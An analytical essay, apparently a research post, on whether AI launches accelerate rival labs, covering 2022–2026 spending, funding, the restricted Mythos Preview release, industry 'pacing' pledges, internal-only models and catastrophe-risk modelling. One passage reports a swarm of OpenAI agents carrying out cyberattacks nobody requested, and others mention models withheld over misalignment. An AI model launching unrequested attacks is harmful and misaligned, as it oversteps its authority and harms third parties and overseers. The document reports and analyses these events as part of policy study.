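The 2025 gap is more than five times as large with the last base as with the second. If the 35 per cent trend starts from 2021 spending instead of 2022 spending, 2025 spending is $20 billion below trend. The early base years also include the pandemic, when people shopped and worked online far more than usual, so none of these rates is a reliable guide to what companies would have spent without ChatGPT. But every rate gives a gap of at least $140 billion in 2026, even when the trend starts from 2021.

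The dip in spending can inflate growth rates that start after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending grew 70 per cent a year, using one definition for the four companies and Oracle. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, during the dip. Vanguard's figures show growth of 38 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, only ten percentage points faster than in the two years before.

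Total spending figures also don't show what companies bought. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing even faster in 2023. The companies' total spending fell in 2023, so they were probably buying AI chips instead of other things. The 2023 surge in chip sales fits the timing of ChatGPT's release better than total spending does, although a new generation of Nvidia chips was reaching customers at the same time.

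### How much of it goes into better models

Only a minority of this spending is capability investment. Google's data centres also run Search and YouTube, and the company doesn't publish how it divides the money. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power from AI chips probably doesn't go to frontier labs, and the labs use part of their share to serve customers.

Computing power for research and training made up 58 per cent of the Chinese developer Z.ai's total spending in the first half of 2025. This was the highest share among the three developers covered in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which repeats Epoch AI's figures. The other two were Anthropic and MiniMax.

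A rough estimate of the share of capital spending that goes to capability investment is the product of three shares: the share of capital spending that goes to AI, the share of that computing power that frontier labs use, and the share of the labs' computing power that goes to research and training. If these are 75, 40 and 60 per cent, the result is 18 per cent. With 60, 25 and 40 per cent it is 6 per cent, and with 90, 50 and 80 per cent it is 36 per cent. The inputs are guesses, because the companies publish none of them.

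If 18 per cent of the $82 billion gap in 2025 went to capabilities, that amounts to about $15 billion. This is close to the $10 billion that Christiano's commenter attributed to ChatGPT, but the gap reflects everything that changed after 2022, not just ChatGPT's launch. The true figure could also be higher, since AI probably received a larger share of the extra spending than of spending overall.

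The labs' own computing bills are a closer measure of investment in capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. But these figures, too, include the cost of serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, so computing cost 55 per cent of revenue. In 2023 computing cost more than ten times revenue, so most of that spending must have gone to research.

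### Training compute

Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs did not obviously speed up after ChatGPT's release. It should have done so soon afterwards if ChatGPT had led labs to train much larger models. Epoch AI estimates that this computing power has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. A single growth rate fits the years before and after ChatGPT reasonably well.

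A small increase in the growth rate of training compute would be hard to detect. If growth was 4.5-fold a year before ChatGPT and 5.5-fold afterwards, the average would still be about fivefold, yet after three years the largest run would use 83 per cent more computing power than on the old path. At fivefold growth, that increase would take four and a half months. A gain of four weeks, Christiano's upper guess, would make the largest run only 13 per cent bigger at any given date. Outsiders' estimates of single training runs are too uncertain to detect a difference that small.

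The series has also become less informative as labs disclose less. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. If the trend had continued, somebody would have trained a model with five times as much computing power by then, but outsiders couldn't confirm that anyone had.

If spending speeds up but training compute does not, the simplest explanation is that the extra money went into serving customers. But faster spending may also have been necessary to keep training compute growing at its old rate. If a dollar buys 40 per cent more computing power each year, the cost of the largest training run rises 3.6-fold a year while total capital spending rises 1.7-fold, so the largest run's share of spending roughly doubles each year. If that share is 0.5 per cent in one year, it is about 20 per cent five years later.

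Labs can't keep increasing their share of chip production like this for long. Epoch AI expects the top labs' growth to depend more on total chip production as their share rises, and says the build-out would then have to speed up for scaling to continue. Growth in training compute might have begun to slow without the extra demand that launches created, so the lack of a visible change in the trend doesn't prove that launches had no effect.

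### Money raised by the labs

Funding rounds have precise dates, but labs don't spend the money on those dates. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, lists the main recent rounds:

| Round | Amount ($ billion) | Company's valuation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 40 announced | 300 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 13 | 183 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 380 |
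| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 committed | 852 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 |

OpenAI's $122 billion is a commitment, not cash received, and Anthropic's $65 billion includes $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. In November 2026 Anthropic also sold shares to the public at $83 each. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls this the largest initial public offering ever. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 801 million new shares, which would raise about $66.5 billion before costs at $83 each.

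Other developers are harder to compare. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026 but then became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose fundraising doesn't show how much money goes to AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams get their money from their parent companies, so they don't appear in funding data.

A large funding round may not lead to more research for some time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Adding funding to capital spending would also count some money twice, because some investors sell computing power to the labs. For example, Google may invest in Anthropic, receive the money back as cloud revenue and spend it on a data centre. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's filing, puts Anthropic's agreements at about $114.5 billion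 with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

Anthropic's revenue growth is enough to explain why it raised so much, even without rivals' launches. Between September 2025 and May 2026, its annualized revenue rose about ninefold, from more than $5 billion to more than $47 billion, while its valuation rose about fivefold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue.

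The labs compete for money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the first to go public would gain an advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. But a case study of Anthropic, described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the company's growth in computing power. If so, a launch that attracts more investment may not let a lab train larger models any sooner.

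### Meta's recruitment drive in 2025

Hiring data are poorer than spending data. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but one advertisement may lead to several hires or none. Estimates of staff numbers also conflict. Those based on press reports imply that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, but since the end of 2023 market research firms have put OpenAI's staff at about twice the press figure.

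Meta's recruitment drive is easier to follow. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 embarrassed Meta, until then the leading American developer of open models. In April Meta released the first Llama 4 models, which disappointed many developers. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking instead of the one it released. It then postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

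In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that such offers were only for a few senior roles. Both men had reasons to distort the truth, since Altman wanted to keep his researchers and Bosworth had to explain the offers to employees who hadn't received one.

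On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 technical recruits in a memo. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from a voice start-up. All of them already worked on AI, so hiring them did not increase the number of people in the field. Four months later, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. High pay may eventually attract more people to AI research, but training them takes years.

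The moves could still have sped up progress at the frontier if the recruits had more computing power at Meta than in their old jobs, or if Meta combined their ideas with its own. They would not have done so if the recruits only helped Meta catch up. OpenAI lost experienced people and had to review its pay.

Even very large pay offers cost little compared with chips. If all 11 recruits had received $100 million, the total would have been 1.5 per cent of Meta's capital spending that year. A company that spends so much on computers has good reason to pay for people who can use them well, whether or not a rival has just launched a product. Meta's hiring drive is good evidence that falling behind makes a company spend more, but it came immediately after the failure of Meta's own Llama 4. Rivals' launches mattered mainly because they set the standard that Llama 4 didn't meet.

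The number of researchers at a lab will also become a less useful measure of its investment in capabilities as AI takes over their work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research". A lab could respond to a launch by giving its agents more computing power without hiring anyone.

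### Other reasons for the rise

Before ChatGPT, labs had some evidence that larger models work better, which helps to explain why training compute was already growing so fast. That evidence is a weaker explanation for the dip in total spending in 2023 and the 75 per cent rise in 2026, because training is only a small part of the total.

Customer demand is the explanation that best fits the recent rise in spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier and Microsoft Azure's was 48 per cent higher, according to *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand. Launches created much of this demand, so it isn't a wholly separate explanation, but a cloud company may build a data centre to meet demand created by ChatGPT without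 treating OpenAI as a rival.

Supply also affects the totals. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. When supply is short, a launch may make companies want to spend more without changing how much they spend that year. This could partly explain why the series is so smooth. In February 2026 Epoch AI predicted first-quarter spending of $155.1 billion from the existing trend, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) later put the actual figure at $156.1 billion.

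Cheap capital doesn't explain why spending rose when it did. S&P Global (2026) found that S&P 500 companies already held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capital spending in 2021, before ChatGPT, and have since used some of it for the build-out. If cheap capital had been the main cause, companies in other industries should have raised their spending too. Instead, five large technology companies' share of S&P 500 capital spending rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 30 per cent in 2025.

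Further increases in capital spending may depend more on lenders and investors. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending had grown 70 per cent a year since GPT-4's release, while the cash from their operations had grown 23 per cent a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta were all spending more cash than they took in.

Government policy probably had a smaller effect. In July 2025 the United States again allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profit in the first year. At a 21 per cent tax rate and an 8 per cent interest rate, deducting $100 at once rather than evenly over five years is worth about $3. A 3 per cent discount may lead companies to buy some equipment sooner, but it can't explain a 75 per cent rise in spending.

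### What companies tell investors about competition

When large companies explain their spending to investors, they mostly talk about customers. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the growth of its cloud business a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Meta is a partial exception. Mark Zuckerberg has said it will have "industry-leading levels of compute", a target it can meet only by building more whenever its rivals do, regardless of customer demand.

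Anthropic's 2026 securities filing connects competition more directly with capability investment. Its risk section, about 94 pages long, lists competition among many other threats, but this is weak evidence because companies disclose almost every risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz points to a more specific statement, which he reads as saying that Anthropic's main plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That gives Anthropic a reason to invest in research, but the reason depends on rivals' progress in general, including progress they haven't released.

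The commitments described in the filing also limit how quickly Anthropic could cut back. Peterson, citing Reuters, puts its infrastructure obligations at no less than $518 billion over about a decade, and says Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of this even if it doesn't use the capacity. As in Loury's race, Anthropic would still owe the money if a competitor launched a better model. It could respond by signing new contracts, or by quickly moving chips from serving customers to training its next model. Moving chips would raise its investment in capabilities without changing its total spending.

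## Restricted release and calls for a slower pace in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and published a detailed account of what it could do, but gave access only to selected organizations. Anthropic had also withheld the first Claude in 2022, but it did not tell the public, so that case could not show how rivals react to news of a model that few people can use.

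### What rivals learned from Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page that introduced the scheme, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, on the day of the announcement, that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that look after important software.

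Several partners, including Google and Nvidia, develop AI models of their own. OpenAI was not among the listed partners. Anthropic gave the partners access for defensive security work, but their staff could still see how well the model performed.

People without access to the model could still read its 244-page model card. It was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it did not sell, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic also explained that the model's security skills came from its general ability to understand and change software. A rival could conclude that it needed only a better coding model to match those skills, which it was probably already trying to build, rather than a special research programme.

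The restriction blocked some of the other ways a launch affects rivals. They lost few customers to a model that only about 50 organizations could use, and they could not easily train their models on its answers. But they still learned what the technology could do, and that kind of news mattered most to the drug companies in Krieger's study. If AI labs behave similarly, a restricted release protects rivals' sales but does little to slow their research.

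OpenAI made a similar announcement a week later, on 14 April, when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of security teams to its programme for verified users, and to reserve the new model for those who passed the strictest checks. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called the announcement in effect a direct response to Anthropic.

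OpenAI had started the programme in February, though, two months before Anthropic's announcement. It wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that it was preparing for more capable models of its own "over the next few months". Mythos Preview may have led OpenAI to widen access or announce its plans sooner. But GPT-5.4-Cyber was an adaptation of an existing model, not a new frontier one. By mid-July OpenAI was also selling the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. That was probably one of the models it was already preparing in April, so its release is not good evidence of a speed-up either.

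### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview had nothing to do with rival labs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for this kind of release in a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab first commits to a release policy, which determines when the defender and the attacker each get the new model. The defender and the attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws.

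The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses it. Each player attempts one step per round, and a better model makes success more likely. Suppose a step succeeds half the time with the new model and a quarter of the time with the old one, except that shipping a finished patch always works. If both sides have the new model, the defender needs seven rounds on average and the attacker four. If only the defender has it, the attacker needs eight, and the patch is more likely to come first than the exploit.

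Shipping the patch does not end the danger, because users take time to install it. An attack that would do damage d on unprotected machines does

d × (1 − c)

once a share c of them have the patch. The attacker can also study the patch to work out what the flaw was, which is often quicker than finding it independently.

Landolt and colleagues find that giving both sides a better model does not help the defender and can make things worse. The defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker. The lab in their game weighs this benefit against the cost of delaying its public release. The researchers used a panel of language models to estimate the abilities of successive real models. Across the range of estimates, an early release to defenders was best for both the defender and the lab. They also cite some practical support from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix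 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

The game has no rival lab in it. Delay costs the lab money, but no competitor can overtake it, copy it or supply the attacker with an equally good model. Suppose attackers have a chance λ per month of getting such a model from somebody else. A planned head start of w months then protects defenders for an average of

(1 − e^(−λw)) / λ

months. With w = 3, that is 2.6 months if λ is 0.1 and 1.6 months if λ is 0.5. If announcing the model makes rivals work faster, λ goes up and the announcement itself shortens the head start. Anthropic could have told defenders privately, but with more than 50 organizations involved the secret would probably not have lasted.

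### From the July statement to the September endorsements

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any lab to slow down, and wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

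The companies kept releasing models that month, though they must have trained most of them before the statement. In August Siegler thought that the labs had "sort of paused" at the frontier, without any formal agreement. He reported that OpenAI had said it was pausing development of some models while it dealt with possible misalignment, and that the company called this "pacing". He also offered less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to control costs before going public. The lull ended early in September, when OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

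Government review may also explain a gap between releases. In early August the leading companies agreed to let the government examine frontier models, under voluntary terms that the administration did not plan to publish (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a later delay the review caused.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in the Hugging Face incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his position within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting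 for the government.

The endorsements committed the labs to very little. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic's one immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). In Berkowitz's account, none of the four men named a model he would postpone.

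Amodei hoped such a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But he argued that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he later estimated at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Most of the extra time would therefore have to come from an agreement with China, or from measures that widen the lead, such as export controls.

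### What the labs did next

Ten days after the endorsements, OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. OpenAI halved its promotional prices. Nolan noted that none of the new models was a major advance in capability, so the releases did not contradict a promise to pace frontier development, but they do show that the labs were competing for customers as hard as before. The one visible change was in testing, where Anthropic said it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment tests to date.

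Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had then shelved a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November, so customers got a new flagship roughly two to six weeks later than planned. The test results are enough to explain the delay, and there is no sign that Google or Anthropic held anything back in response.

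On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and neither account mentions a limit on the pace of development. OpenAI introduced a series of products the same day, including a personal assistant. Nothing in the accord required it to wait, and because it had planned the event in advance, the timing doesn't show that it was ignoring the accord.

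Releases did not slow down in the autumn. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later. That makes at least six models from three companies in seven weeks. In the list by Thomas and colleagues, which ends in May 2026, four companies averaged about 3.3 models per seven weeks. The two counts may follow different rules, and these were unusually busy weeks. The labs had also probably done much of the work on these models before 12 September, so the releases are weak evidence of whether the labs slowed the training of their next ones.

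In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance frontier capabilities to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

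This is a cut in capability investment, which makes it more informative than a late product. It may still delay the model by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start with a better design. Rivals could respond by slowing down or speeding up. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm slows down when its rival does. But Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab slightly behind Anthropic might see a chance to overtake it.

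The four tests separate the main changes in behaviour:

| Change | Planned before? | Dated change | Enough time for another lab's action to cause it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber | The access programme was | 14 April | Yes, for an adapted model | Not known |
| OpenAI promises access for evaluators | No sign of it | September | Yes | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No, it had planned a release | September | Yes, but failed tests explain it | No, a successor came out in November |
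| Anthropic delays pretraining | No, it had planned to start in November | From November to January | Yes, but Anthropic gives its own reasons | Until January at least |

OpenAI's promise about evaluators is the clearest case of one lab following another's restraint, and it is the change that takes the least time away from research. News of Anthropic's training delay came out only in late November, so early December was too soon to expect rivals to respond.

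Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic could set the same example from second place, and that its present course induces other labs to race towards superintelligence. Amodei agrees that the example would still work from second place, though less powerfully. They disagree about whether the extra influence of leading is worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either effect.

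### Models that stay inside the lab

By November some employees wanted to go further than delaying releases. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents in the Hugging Face incident were running on unreleased models.

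A model that stays inside the lab takes no customers from rivals and gives them nothing to copy. They see no price, no usage figures and perhaps no test results. But the lab can still use it for research. If a model makes research s times as fast, using it internally for T months gives the lab

(s − 1)T

months of extra progress at the old pace. With s = 1.25, six months of internal use are worth a month and a half. The lab also needs no chips to serve the model to the public, so it can put more of them into experiments. It does give up the revenue that would have paid for further research.

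The frontier includes unreleased models, so it can move faster while public releases slow down. The four tests would then be of little use to outsiders, who would have no date for an unreleased model and could not see how rivals responded.

The labs have publicized some results from their best models without releasing the models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI published hundreds of proofs that an unreleased model had helped to produce. Rivals learn from such results that a much stronger model is possible, and sometimes roughly what it costs to run, which gives them a reason to invest even though customers can't use the model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes one research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. That would cost about $1,250 at the highest current list prices and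 about $3,900 at Mythos Preview's price.

Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

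Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic can keep working with its older model during each wait. The formula applied to Google's reorganization gives a delay of 14(1 − 1/s) days per wait, where s is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. Six waits would delay the last generation by about 17 days if each new model makes research 25 per cent faster, and by six weeks if each doubles its speed.

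## How a lab can weigh the speed-up in a launch decision

A lab with a finished model can launch it now or later, launch it quietly, give it to selected users or keep it for its own staff. It can forecast how each choice would affect its revenue, but usually has only a vague idea of the effect on its rivals' pace. OpenAI asked forecasters about this before it launched GPT-4 but published no figures. Even a rough estimate helps the lab see which guesses its decision depends on.

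### Estimating the speed-up

For one rival, the expected lasting speed-up in months is

p × m × (1 − c) × k.

Here p is the chance that the rival responds, and m is the number of months by which its next release then moves. The chance that another launch would soon have had the same effect is c. The last input, k, is the part of the movement that lasts and leaves the frontier further ahead. If p is 0.5, m is 2, c is 0.4 and k is 0.25, the result is

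0.5 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 months,

or about four and a half days.

Other defensible inputs give very different answers. If the rival has a 25% chance of responding, would act one month earlier, has an 80% chance of being prompted by something else anyway, and keeps 10% of the gain, the speed-up is 0.005 months, or less than four hours. If the rival is certain to respond, acts six months earlier, would have had no other prompt, and keeps the whole gain, the speed-up is six months, which is 1,200 times as long.

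| Input | Example | What earlier cases suggest |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a response | 0.5 | 46 per cent of Dutch brands changed their promotions after a rival's price promotion; competitors reacted to two thirds of industrial launches |
| m, months moved | 2 | At most 20 days for GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3; probably a few months for Bard after ChatGPT |
| c, chance that another launch would have done the same | 0.4 | High for ChatGPT, with GPT-4 less than four months away; lower for GPT-3, which may have been 11 months ahead of its time |
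| k, part that lasts | 0.25 | About zero for GPT-5.2; 0.2 for Google's reorganization, if it made research 25 per cent faster |

A lab using the formula has to measure m against a world with no similar launch, or it will count the next lab's launch twice, once in m and again in c. The formula also leaves out the effect on a rival that buys more chips but releases its next model on the original date, since m is then zero. In that case, the lab should measure m from the rival's first release that does come out earlier. If the gain keeps growing after that, k is greater than 1.

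The inputs also tend to move together. A launch that surprises everyone is likely to have a high p, m and k and a low c. Suppose a lab thinks its launch has a 95 per cent chance of being like the example and a 5 per cent chance of causing the full six-month speed-up. The expected speed-up is then 0.44 months, three times the figure for the example. The lab can probably ignore that 5 per cent chance for an ordinary upgrade, but not for the first product of its kind.

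### Putting a price on a month

Whether losing four and a half days matters depends on how dangerous it is to lose that time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to estimate that danger. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers.

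Catastrophe can come from using a model that is already dangerous or from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research gradually lowers both dangers. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. Gan defines "the value of a month" as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay.

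A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if that value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25 per cent, π is a half and κ is 0.075, which gives a threshold of about 8.3 per cent. If one rule bound all the labs, nobody could gain a lead by hurrying, each lab would count the danger to all of them, and the threshold would drop to r. The racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. That rule leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research, which is enough to finish because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months.

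The 8.3 per cent is also the value of a month at the racing labs' pace. It refers to cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the danger over time and gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.39. If a launch speeds up all three labs by 0.15 months, it adds 0.15 × 0.083, or 0.0125, to H. The probability rises by about

e^(−1.39) × 0.0125 = 0.003,

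or 0.3 percentage points. Gan also works through a case in which the racing labs face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| | 75 per cent case | 25 per cent case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month, in cumulative hazard | 8.3 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Added probability if all three labs speed up by 0.15 months | 0.31 points | 0.19 points |
| Added probability if only one lab does | 0.10 points | 0.06 points |

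A month is worth about a fifth as much in the second case, but the added probability falls by only about 40 per cent. Extra danger matters only in worlds that would otherwise have survived, and the second case has three times as many of them.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. In surveys, AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent, but below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the labs put that much into research. The model also can't evaluate a six-month speed-up, because the takeoff still lasts 14.6 months if the labs put 95 per cent of their computing power into research. A launch before the takeoff begins would make it start earlier, whereas the model evaluates a shorter takeoff.

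In Gan's baseline, a month of delay would have negative value if safety research taught the labs nothing, because the delay would only prolong the danger. The case for going slower therefore depends on people using the extra time for productive safety research.

### What each option changes

Launching later mainly changes when rivals respond. If another lab launches something similar in the meantime, the speed-up still happens, though the lab that waited did not cause it. A launch with little publicity may still attract wide attention, as ChatGPT's did, and a restricted release with published test results, like that of Mythos Preview, still shows rivals what is possible.

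Keeping the model inside the lab probably lowers p the most, but it also frees the chips that would have served customers. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. If a lab moves a tenth of all its computing power from customers to research, research's share goes from 50 to 60 per cent and its pace increases by

√(0.6 / 0.5) − 1 = 9.5 per cent.

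After two months the lab has gained 0.19 months of progress, more than the 0.15 months the launch would have given a rival. So withholding a model may speed up frontier progress unless the lab also keeps the spare chips out of capability research.

Labs have commercial reasons to withhold models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected companies increasingly to reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Researchers mentioned protecting a competitive advantage as a reason in 12 interviews and scarce computing power in ten. In ten interviews, researchers also mentioned the opposite pressure, that labs must launch products to bring in revenue and investment. A startup founder said that "holding a model back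 is expensive". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lab that withholds a model is being careful or trying to beat its competitors.

A lab could also publish all its capability findings. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings at once, all would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. But this works only if every lab takes part. A lab that publishes alone helps its rivals, and even an industry-wide practice would pass the findings to foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

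### What a launch can do for safety

The revenue from a launch can pay for safety research, but it usually pays for much more capability research. In Gan's baseline, a lab that spends extra revenue on computing power puts ten times as much of it into capabilities as into safety. Revenue is a better argument for launching if the lab commits an unusually large share of it to safety. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though they would also race harder.

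Labs also learn about their models' failures from launches. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing steadily stronger systems and learning from how people use each one. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but it now thinks that AI will improve step by step, so failures in current systems are a good guide to failures in later ones.

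A lab can learn some of this without a public launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model designed for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A lab learns less from internal use about how strangers will misuse a product or how millions of ordinary people will come to depend on it.

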